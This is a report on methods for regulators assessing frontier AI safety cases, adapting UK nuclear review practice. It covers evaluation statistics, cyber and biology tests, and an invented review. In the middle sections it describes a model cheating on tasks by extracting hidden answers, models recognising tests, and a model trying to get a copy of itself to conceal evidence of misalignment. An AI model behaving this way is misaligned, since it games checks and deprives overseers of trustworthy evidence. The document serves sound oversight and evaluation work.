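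For misuse, it is better to count whole attacks. If ten skilled teams each spend 100 hours on the safeguards and none succeeds, the table gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such teams that would. A bound of 1% would require about 300 teams, all unsuccessful, and would apply only to attackers who resemble the people the developer hired. A developer can therefore rarely support a very low rate of successful misuse by counting attacks alone, and also needs other evidence, such as how quickly it detects an attack and closes the account.

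### A trial that found no difference

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology shows how little a null result can prove. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off.

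Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The result is therefore weak evidence for a developer's claim that its model gives novices no help.

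The interval is so wide because nearly everybody failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, it would have needed more than 300 people per group, about four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

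Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis and did it to make up for the low completion rates, so an assessor should give it less weight than a planned one.

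The trial can support the limited claim that models from mid-2025 probably did not multiply novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much help the developer considers dangerous, which it should decide before seeing the data. The trial would be useful evidence that the models fall below a threefold threshold, but it would not show whether they fall below a 1.5-fold one.

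The design was strong in some respects. The researchers registered the main outcome beforehand, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either side.

Elicitation was weaker in this trial, as participants had four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models it used are now more than a year old. A developer that cites the trial for a 2026 model would have to explain why the result still holds.

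### One test with three scores

A scoring rule can matter more than the number of trials. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

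| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it is not a neutral choice. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

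How to score cheating depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model cannot do long research projects, a stolen answer is no evidence that it can, so METR's standard method makes sense. If the claim is that the model cannot break out of a restricted environment, stealing the answer is direct evidence against the claim. If the claim is that the model follows its instructions, every attempt to cheat counts as a failure, even if it did not work.

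Guidance should require the developer to choose the scoring rule before testing and to report the results under the other reasonable rules. If the claim holds under only one rule, the developer has to justify that rule from the wording of the claim. The assessor should also read some of the transcripts, because METR can classify only the cheating it detects. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

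METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. An assessor would need to examine those scores, because the conclusion depends more on them than on METR's own measurement.

The arrangement also shows why an outside tester is not always independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator could get much stronger evidence from the same testers by asking them directly for their full report, without the developer's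 approval.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks that it calls cyber ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

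| Version | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26.2% to 87.8% |

The intervals overlap so much that these counts alone cannot show an improvement. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally capable. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

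The exact success rate hardly matters for an inability claim, because one complete attack shows that the model can carry it out. Attackers can also keep trying. At a success rate of 6.7%, the bottom of the earlier version's interval, ten attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and at 30% the chance is 97%.

A run of failures is much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the first set of tests, failed all ten attempts at the attack, though it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. By the bound derived earlier, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A developer that claims inability from ten failures should have to run many more attempts or show that the model was far from succeeding.

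The assessor also needs to know why a model failed. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The tests probably understate the model's ability because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, and results were still improving at that limit. In other ways, they probably overstate it, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Nobody has measured either error, so it would be wrong to assume that they cancel out.

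The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British nuclear industry guide, tells authors to identify each optimistic and pessimistic assumption explicitly. An AI developer should likewise list each known bias in its tests, with the direction and, if possible, the size.

Anthropic also began using a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview without changing the model's name. A safety case that cited only the earlier result would immediately have been out of date. The developer should therefore identify the exact checkpoint it tested, and retest if it deploys another.

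Claims that cover future models need a margin too. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length would increase by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Two later models exceeded the trend. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and says this understates what they can do. A developer therefore should not use task lengths measured under that limit as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

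### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it otherwise would. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves well in 30,000 tests because it recognises them all, the results can't be used to set an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

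This problem weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A successful attack is strong evidence of ability once the testers have ruled out cheating, but a failure may mean either that the model lacked the ability or that it held back. Similarly, misconduct in a test is a warning even if the model knew it was being tested, while good conduct is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

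METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch more worrying behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it makes guidance harder to write, because a developer that fixed the misbehaviour would get the same test results as one that taught its model to hide it. Assessors need evidence from outside the test to tell the two cases apart.

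Some of that evidence may be in the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR in unedited form. The assessor can check how often the model mentions being tested and whether its results differ when it does. This comparison is imperfect because a model is more likely to mention being tested when the task looks artificial, and artificial tasks may differ from realistic ones in other ways. A better experiment would give the model plain and realistic versions of the same task. If it does worse or behaves better in the plain version, the developer should rely on the realistic version and treat even that result with caution.

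Written reasoning is useful only if the model has no reason to disguise it. A safety case should therefore disclose whether the developer, at any stage of training, penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with not doing this. The assessor can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records from real use. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks the usual tests before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

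If a developer lacks good evidence about whether its model can recognise tests, it should not get credit for the model's apparent inability or good behaviour where the model would have a reason to pretend. The developer can still argue from safeguards that work whatever the model intends, such as access controls.

### Combining confidence across a case

Each claim in a safety case carries some doubt, and the assessor has to decide how much doubt remains about the main one. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper on confidence applies Assurance 2.0 to this problem. The method assigns probabilities to the claims only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters.

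For each piece of evidence, the method separates how likely a claim is from how much the evidence contributed. One measure of the contribution is *P(C|E)* − *P(C)*, the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence minus its probability before. Suppose an assessor was already 95% sure that a small model could not plan a cyberattack, and a test raises this to 96%. She can be confident in the claim, but the developer should get little credit for the test.

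A second test adds the most evidence when its result would be surprising given the first test alone, but expected if the claim is true. Two multiple-choice tests on the same subject therefore usually provide less evidence than one multiple-choice test and a practical trial.

To combine the claims, Barrett and colleagues use two formulas. For a claim that holds whenever all of its supporting claims *S₁* to *Sₙ* hold, the product method multiplies their probabilities:

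*P(C)* = *P(S₁)* × *P(S₂)* × … × *P(Sₙ)*

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each supporting claim is false and subtracts the total from one:

*P(C)* ≥ 1 − [(1 − *P(S₁)*) + … + (1 − *P(Sₙ)*)]

In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They assign a probability of 0.6 to detecting the attack within a day, 0.9 to revising the safety case within five days and 0.8 to shutting the model down within one more day. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.43, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound of 0.3. Each step also depends on assumptions, for instance that a successful shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. When they include doubts about these assumptions, the product falls to 0.2 and the lower bound falls below zero, so they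 round it up to zero.

The product method requires the supporting claims to be independent, which is doubtful here because the same staff and budget might serve all three steps. The sum-of-doubts method does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the sum of the chances that each is false, however the claims are related. The sum is therefore safer when an assessor does not know how the claims are related.

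Both formulas penalise thoroughness, because a developer that divides a vague claim into ten precise ones adds ten sources of doubt and gets a lower total, even though its argument is easier to check. In this small example, each of the seven components must be nearly certain for the total to reach 95%, and a full safety case has many more components. Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments to correct for this penalty, but they make the result more subjective.

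Many safety engineers distrust numerical confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates of numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing whether they work, and that some methods give implausible results. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. The creators of Assurance 2.0 themselves say the absolute values carry little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two reviewers who tried to weigh the case's evidence formally found the exercise useful but not its outputs.

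These objections are strong enough that guidance should not set a pass mark for overall confidence. A developer could reach any pass mark by raising a few estimates that nobody can check. The arithmetic can still help to find weak points. In the example, raising the chance of detecting an attack from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the product by half, whereas making it certain that the safety case will be revised increases it by only a ninth. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and this would hold even if the estimates were moderately wrong.

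The assessor should also separate measured probabilities from estimated ones. A failure rate from 3,000 representative trials and an engineer's guess of 0.1% may look the same in a formula, but only the first is based on data. A safety case should state the source of each number.

### When expert judgement may count

Every AI safety case depends on expert judgement somewhere. For example, someone must judge whether a test task is enough like a real attack, and there may be no experiment that could settle the question. ONR accepts expert judgement that is sufficiently rigorous and has been sufficiently challenged, but guidance for AI needs to define those conditions in more detail.

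The biology trial gives a rare check on how well experts predict this kind of result. Before the results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was and expected a much clearer benefit from AI than the trial found. Expert advice and pilot tests had also misled the researchers about individual tasks. For example, they expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Overestimating AI's effect is the more cautious error, but an assessor cannot count on future forecasts to err in the same direction.

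Expert judgement should therefore count only where a direct test is impossible, unsafe or out of proportion to the risk. A developer should not use experts to explain away a bad result without testing their explanation. For example, if experts say a model passed a dangerous-ability test only because the questions had leaked into its training data, the developer can test the model again with new questions.

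The safety case should state the experts' qualifications, any ties to the developer, what they knew, their reasons, and any disagreement among them. The experts should give their first estimates separately, before they see the result or hear one another's views, and at least one person should be assigned to argue against the claim. In the Delphi method, which Barrett and colleagues recommend, experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each.

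Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with AI. They had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel's probabilities matched outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 past questions. They then asked the panel about defeaters in the cyber safety case. It gave a 67% chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down and a 19% chance that models scheme to get round fine-tuning. The spread between repeated runs was about five or six percentage points.

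The small spread means the method is repeatable, which is only one of the six tests. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The panel also gives more weight to members whose answers change least between rounds, which could favor members that fail to update as much as members that know more. Success on general forecasting questions is little evidence that the panel can estimate how likely a model is to scheme. An assessor could use such a panel to suggest doubts she had not considered, but she should give its percentages no weight until someone has compared them with what happened with real systems.

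## Setting out the review procedure and the rating of findings

Assessors do not have time to apply six tests to every result in a safety case, so they need a procedure for choosing what to examine and deciding what to do about the faults they find. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) describes how ONR's inspectors do this for both safety cases and security plans. Dallas, a principal inspector, does not present this procedure as the definitive way to conduct an assessment.

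Issue 1.2, from 2022, still appears to be current. ONR's list of guides gives its next review date as November 2027, and ONR's *Regulatory guidance* does not include it among recent updates. The list can lag, however, as it shows Issue 7.1 of another guide that ONR cites elsewhere as Issue 7.2, from 2024. Parts of the procedure are out of date. It refers inspectors to the safety case guide that ONR replaced in June 2026, and its rating criteria use eight qualities of a good case, while the new guide has nine, including "implementable", which has no counterpart in the procedure.

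### Expectations before reading

Before starting an assessment, an ONR inspector should know its purpose, its scope and whether she is qualified to do it. Outside contractors can contribute technical work but cannot make the decision. Dallas also warns that where two specialists' areas meet, each may assume that the other has checked something. In an AI review, the security expert and the machine learning expert might each assume that the other had checked which tools the model had during its tests. The lead assessor should therefore write down who covers each part.

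Inspectors must tell their managers about conflicts of interest. An AI regulator should ask about past jobs, shares and job offers, because people qualified to review frontier models will often have worked for the companies that build them.

Deadlines are another source of pressure. Under ONR's procedure, a dutyholder's timetable can affect the order of assessments but not their depth. This rule is easier to keep in nuclear regulation, where ONR typically gives its findings on a ten-yearly safety review about nine months after the submission and its decision after a year. An AI assessor may have only a few weeks before a newer model supersedes the one she is reviewing.

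Dallas tells inspectors to avoid "passive reading". Before reading much of the case, the inspector works out which topics it should address and which good practice applies. She then compares the case with these expectations, and repeats the exercise as she learns more. This is especially good at revealing omissions, which are often the most serious faults and may not be apparent from the document itself.

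Assessors would do better to write and date their expectations before anyone opens the case. For a cyber case, an assessor might write one page on the attackers, tools and number of attempts she expects the tests to cover. If she lists fine-tuning and the case leaves it out, she will notice, whereas someone who began with the developer's list of contents might not. Google DeepMind's reviewers wrote down their doubts only after reading the case, so the developer's account could already have influenced them.

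An AI assessor has little relevant good practice to draw on, so she will have to take many of her expectations from the assessment principles and from reports of incidents at other companies.

### Whether the case is ready for review

ONR normally expects the dutyholder to have approved a safety case before submitting it. If time is short, the dutyholder's review and ONR's can overlap, but ONR must base its final assessment on the approved version. The dutyholder can also present the case at a meeting, which Dallas considers useful for helping the inspector understand it faster. An AI assessor should write down her expectations before that meeting, or the presentation will shape them.

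The inspector then checks whether the case is coherent, complete and detailed enough to assess. In assessing it, she should first consider whether it serves the people in the dutyholder's organisation for whom it was written. If it fails to demonstrate its conclusion, she should not hesitate to reject it and name the specific shortfalls. Dallas advises caution about cases with a lot of evidence and very little argument, or the reverse. Assessors of AI safety cases will probably see more of the first kind, because system cards contain many test results and leave most of the argument implicit.

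Under ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), inspectors treat a serious fault in an approved safety case as a sign of problems in the dutyholder's whole process for producing safety cases. They look at how many problems the dutyholder's independent reviewers and safety committee raised, since relying heavily on these late checks suggests that the earlier steps are weak. Inspectors also ask staff whether they feel free to raise doubts and whether managers would delay a programme because of a problem with its safety case, and ask for examples.

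ONR lists pressures that can undermine every step of the process at once, including tight deadlines, commercial motives and incentive schemes. AI developers face all of these. An assessor could ask to see the internal reviewers' comments on earlier drafts and what the authors did about each one. If she finds a serious fault in her first week and the internal reviewers had no comments, she has a reason to doubt the developer's other safety cases.

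Third-party compliance reviews of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe could provide much of this information, but they cannot replace an assessment of the case. One shortcoming that ONR reproduces from the Nimrod review is that audits tended to look at the process rather than the substance of safety cases. The Ministry of Defence appeared to have a robust process, with independent assessment, but an assumption that the aircraft was safe undermined it. A regulator could have a third party check the developer's procedures so that its own assessors can concentrate on the evidence.

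### Choosing samples

ONR's inspectors seldom assess a whole submission. They review the main claims and arguments broadly, then take most of their samples from areas where safety significance, novelty or uncertainty is high, and a few from less important areas. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow subject and examines it in detail, following several levels of references if necessary. When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each just as thoroughly.

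In an AI safety case, a slice might start with the claim that a model cannot complete a certain cyberattack. The assessor goes from the claim to the table of results, then to the scoring rule, the list of test runs and finally the log of a single run, which records every command the model typed. At each level she checks that the material supports the statement above it. If the table reports 300 runs, for example, there should be 300 logs.

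The novelty criterion barely narrows the choice for frontier AI, because most of the case will be novel. An assessor could instead take her first slice from the result that would most weaken the main claim if it were wrong, and her second from whatever has changed most since the developer's last case. She should also choose something at random, so that the developer cannot predict which parts she will examine.

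Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most inspections. The inspector should normally choose them, so that the dutyholder cannot pick favourable ones. If she finds a weakness, it is "most unlikely to be an isolated case", so she takes more samples to see how widespread it is. She checks these only for that weakness.

Three or four samples are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If half of all records contain a fault, a random sample of four has a 94% chance of including a faulty one. If one record in ten contains it, the chance is 34%. Four clean records are therefore weak evidence that rare faults are absent. A rare fault can matter a great deal in an AI case, where a single successful attack may disprove the claim.

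AI assessors work with digital records, so they can read a few logs closely to discover what kinds of fault exist, then use software to search the rest for the same faults. This gives them an advantage over an inspector looking for a badly fitted valve, who has to visit every valve.

### Checking the real system

A safety case sometimes describes the plant as the operator intends it to be, not as it is. Dallas wants inspectors to test such claims, preferably by inspecting specific features of the site. If the procedures in the case are not in use, the inspector responsible for the site decides whether to take enforcement action.

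For AI, the most important comparison is between the system the developer tested and the one people use. The assessor needs the exact checkpoint, instructions, tools, filters and limits for both. She can compare the model files by their hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents change. She should watch the developer's staff compute the hashes instead of accepting a list. She can then give both systems the same tasks and ask for an explanation if their scores differ by more than the scores from repeated runs of one system.

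If the model is unreleased, the reviewer will have to work on the developer's computers. She can check the scoring by reading logs there, but to find out whether the testers tried hard enough, she has to run the model herself, with time to try other tools and prompts. Her report should list every check she could not make, so that readers don't assume she made it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing practice. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with an internal review and one by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning. It has since reviewed the company's 2026 reporting. Such reviews give outsiders a second opinion from people who have seen more than the public, but METR has no legal power to demand anything that Anthropic withholds.

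The 2025 review also suggests that a reviewer should record her view of the conclusion separately from her view of the argument. She may believe a model is safe for reasons the developer never gave, such as its poor performance on unrelated tests. The developer's case is still weak in that situation, and its argument may fail for the next model.

Confidential evidence makes record-keeping harder. When an ONR inspector cannot store a classified document on ONR's system, her record should explain how to obtain it, typically from the dutyholder. An AI regulator that copied this rule would depend on the developer to preserve evidence against itself. The assessor should therefore record the hash of each file she relies on, and the regulator should require the developer to keep those files for a fixed period. Anyone who reopens the review can then check whether the files have changed.

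### Accepting somebody's word

Inspectors often ask questions during an assessment, and sometimes the answer is only a spoken assurance. If the point is key to the judgement, the inspector should ask for the evidence. Where none exists, Dallas lets her accept the assurance if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The safety case would stand without it.
- There is little or no room for misunderstanding.
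- It is a matter of fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
- The speaker is competent, well informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating somebody else's word.
- Earlier inspections have established that it is true.

The inspector records the assurance and the name of the person who gave it. If the matter is central to the case, the dutyholder must supply further evidence, even if that means repeating the original work and recording it this time.

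Requiring only one condition is too generous. Read literally, it would let an inspector accept a manager's opinion on a minor point just because he expressed it clearly. AI guidance should accept an assurance only when the point is minor and factual and the speaker knows it first-hand. An engineer could vouch that she switched on the model's web browser before a practice run, but not that the model was trying its best, because that is an opinion. The model's own answer should not count, since a model can be wrong about its own configuration and nobody can hold it responsible.

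A developer may also ask the assessor how to fix a fault. ONR wants its inspectors to be constructive and explain what the law requires, but the dutyholder has to be responsible for the solution. That division of responsibility matters at least as much in AI, because an assessor who designs a developer's new test will later judge her own work and may reveal what she learned from a competitor's confidential case.

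### Safety cases written partly by AI

In June 2026, ONR added its first guidance on the use of AI in safety cases. A case should be transparent about where and how the dutyholder used AI, for instance to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. ONR describes this as an initial expectation until it revises its principles.

The draft principles are less strict than the guide, because they call for disclosure only when AI's influence is substantial. A dutyholder that used AI to tidy its sentences would have to disclose this under the guide but probably not under the draft.

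A general statement about AI use reveals little, as ONR's disclosure shows. ONR had planned a phase of "AI-enhanced drafting" for the revised principles, but its consultation document covers the subject in one sentence and does not identify any AI-assisted passages. The guide asks dutyholders for more than this.

A regulator would learn more by asking whether developers used AI for particular tasks than by requiring them to disclose every use. Most developers probably use their own models for routine writing, so the broader rule would produce the same sentence in every safety case. The developer could state whether AI wrote any of the argument, scored test results, summarised logs or searched for doubts, and for each of these tasks name the model and the person who checked its work. Routine editing would need no disclosure.

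An AI system under review may have helped to write its own safety case, a problem that nuclear safety cases do not have. If the claim is that a model does not deceive its developer, a summary of the logs by that same model is very weak evidence. The developer should have people or a different model summarize the logs, preferably a model with different training.

The assessor should start at least one thin slice from an AI-written passage. Fluent text can cite a real test that does not support the claim, and she will discover this only by opening the test report. Assessors should also disclose their own use of AI and should not use a developer's model to judge that developer's case.

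### Whether to write a counter-case

Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators should consider "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside developers' safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases, but this is a stronger objection to replacing the safety case with a risk case than to adding a risk case to challenge it.

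One of the traps ONR takes from Kelly is an "imbalance of skills", where an organisation has people who can build a safety case but lacks people who can criticise its assumptions. Asking someone to argue against the case is a direct way to supply that criticism.

A full counter-case has drawbacks, though. Google DeepMind's reviewers wrote counter-cases, but they had already raised many of their findings as doubts on first reading, so it is unclear how much the extra work added. A counter-case can also shift the burden of proof. The developer has to demonstrate safety, and an assessor can reject a case without showing that the model is dangerous. If the assessor writes a long argument that the model is dangerous and the developer refutes it, the developer may claim that the refutation proves its own case.

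A short counter-case would keep most of the benefit. For high-stakes decisions, a team member other than the lead could write two pages on the most plausible route to harm that the developer's evidence does not rule out. The developer would then reply with evidence or narrow its claim. The counter-case should affect the rating only if it identifies a specific gap in the case.

### Recording reasons and giving a rating

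An accident would probably happen long after the assessment, so an inspector needs a record she can use to defend her judgement years later. The legal standard Dallas gives is that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have done the same assessment. Her report should state explicitly how far the case meets relevant good practice, rather than remark generally that it meets the intent of the principles. ONR has procedures for peer review and for resolving professional disagreements. An AI assessor should also record the evidence she asked for and did not receive.

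In formal assessments for permission, the inspector gives the submission one of three ratings. She chooses the one that fits her findings best overall.

| Rating | Typical findings | ONR's response | Possible response by an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Minor shortfalls, if any, against good practice | Recommend permission and leave improvements to the dutyholder | Accept the case and list the improvements |
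| Amber | A significant shortfall, or many technical problems that need follow-up | Consider withholding permission, and track the shortfalls until the dutyholder resolves them | Set a date for new evidence and oppose wider access until then |
| Red | Major inadequacies or a major breach of standards | Withhold permission; if the case was meant to justify continued operation, direct the dutyholder to shut down | Block or restrict the model where the law allows; otherwise publish a recommendation against its use |

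The rating applies to the case as the dutyholder formally submitted it. If ONR's intervention leads to a better version, ONR can grant permission, but the original rating stands and ONR follows up the failure in the dutyholder's process. Answers that only clarify the case do not affect the rating, and inspectors do not rate drafts. An AI regulator should adopt these rules, because otherwise a developer could submit a poor case, rely on the assessors to find its faults and still receive a green rating.

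Rating a case by best overall fit is riskier, because an assessor who weighs all its qualities together could give a green rating to a case that is clear, well organised and candid but rests on one invalid test. For AI safety cases, reviewers should rate each finding separately by what would happen to the main claim if the finding were correct. They should rate the case no higher than its worst finding about that claim.

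Dallas expects most dutyholders to be green most of the time. An AI regulator should not expect this of its first cases, and assessors should not conclude from a long series of ambers that they are too strict. The regulator should also explain to the public that it is rating the case, not the model. A harmless model can have a red case if its developer argued badly, and a green case does not mean that the model poses no risk.

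### An invented review

The company, model and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield wants to release a model called Heron 2 in six weeks. Larkfield claims that until 31 March 2027 the hosted model, even without safeguards, cannot complete an attack on a company's network without human help. Its main evidence is 300 runs of a simulated 30-step attack, none of which succeeded. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%.

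Two assessors share 40 working days, about half the effort that went into the review of Google DeepMind's case.

| Step | Assessor-days |
|---|---|
| Check competence, conflicts of interest and scope | 2 |
| Write down expectations | 3 |
| Hear Larkfield's presentation and read the main argument | 4 |
| First slice: from the claim to the logs of the attack runs | 10 |
| Second slice: compare the tested system with the one for release | 6 |
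| Reserve for following up defects | 5 |
| Question staff and look at the internal review | 3 |
| Write a short counter-case | 3 |
| Write the report, rate the case and respond to peer review | 4 |

The lead assessor expects the case to explain why the runs failed, but it gives only the number of failures. She therefore chooses the failed runs for her first slice and picks four of their logs at random. The third log stops in the middle of a command at step 23. The testing software had run out of memory and crashed, but Larkfield had scored the run as a failure by the model.

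She uses some of the reserve to search all 300 logs for the same fault and finds 84 crashes. Removing those runs would leave 216 failures and raise the upper bound only from 1% to about 1.4%. But the software crashed mostly in long sessions, and the model's most successful attempts were also its longest. Of the 60 runs that got past step 20, 51 crashed.

Larkfield therefore has only nine complete runs that show what Heron 2 does after step 20. All nine failed, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 28% from that point. Since a fifth of all runs got that far, the model might complete roughly 6% of its attacks. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

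Reviewers find no defect in the second slice. The model files have the same hash, the tools and instructions match, and both systems score about the same on 20 tasks.

A Larkfield manager tells the assessors that the crashed runs were "going nowhere anyway". The assessors don't accept this, because it is an opinion on a point central to the case. The company then offers to repeat the 84 crashed runs. That would not be enough either, because the 216 runs it kept would still be mostly ones where the model made little progress. Larkfield has to fix the software and repeat all 300 runs.

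The assessors rate the case amber. A green rating would be wrong because the defect affects the main evidence for the main claim. They have no proof that the model can complete the attack and no sign that Larkfield hid the crashes, so they do not choose red. If they work for a regulator that can refuse a release, they recommend withholding permission until the new results arrive. Otherwise, they publish the rating and recommend that Larkfield delay the release.

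They also ask how the fault got through Larkfield's own review. The minutes show that its safety committee saw only the table of results, so the assessors ask the company to have someone outside the testing team read a sample of logs before the committee approves another case.

If none of the 300 new runs succeeds, Larkfield can submit a revised case with much better support for its inability claim, although the first submission keeps its amber rating. If even one run completes the attack without human help, the claim is false, and Larkfield will instead have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

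## Checking how the guidance affects assessors' judgement

Another pair of assessors could follow the same procedure on Larkfield's case and miss the crashes. With 84 crashed runs among 300, four logs picked at random would all be complete about 27% of the time. Those assessors might rate the case green and leave a careful record of their reasons. A regulator therefore needs to check how its guidance affects assessors. Experience in nuclear power and military aviation suggests that guidance often doesn't have the effects its drafters wanted.

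### How guidance changes a judgement

An assessor who has read a list of common faults will look for those faults. This helps when the list is good, but it leaves her less time for anything else. A long list could make her worse at noticing a fault that nobody has seen before.

Guidance can also determine what an inspector does when she is unsure. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by John Fingleton, recommends that the government direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". An inspector with a mild doubt about such a risk would then have to accept it as ALARP. If the dutyholder had to remove the doubt instead, she would ask for more evidence about the same plant.

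When assessors follow the same guidance, their decisions should become more alike. ONR wrote its inspection guide on safety documentation partly "to facilitate a consistent approach". Consistency is fairer to developers, because the result depends less on who reads the case. But if the guidance contains a mistake, every assessor who follows it will make the same mistake.

A published principle also protects an assessor who refuses a case. The developer then has to argue about the principle and the evidence, and can't as easily dismiss the refusal as one person's opinion. But the principle can equally protect an assessor who accepts a bad case because it satisfied every item. Fingleton complains that the nuclear system lets people excuse poor outcomes by pointing to "excellent" adherence to process.

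Developers read the guidance too and write what they think the assessor wants. ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* warns that dutyholders must not view it as a template and that following it does not guarantee approval. A company worried about delay may still copy it, because a familiar layout seems safer than an original argument.

### Length and caution in nuclear safety cases

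Fingleton's taskforce reports that British nuclear safety cases have grown so long and technical that readers cannot "see the wood for the trees". The safety, environmental and planning documents for a project often run to tens of thousands of pages. Companies and regulators outsource much of the assessment work, which sustains consultancies that have little reason to simplify it.

The taskforce blames ONR's guidance less than the way people use it. Designers treat the principles and guides as requirements, and some call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice". Companies follow the text when they lack the experienced staff to defend an alternative. When the newest plant has an extra feature, inspectors and designers may expect it at the next plant, even if the risk there is no greater.

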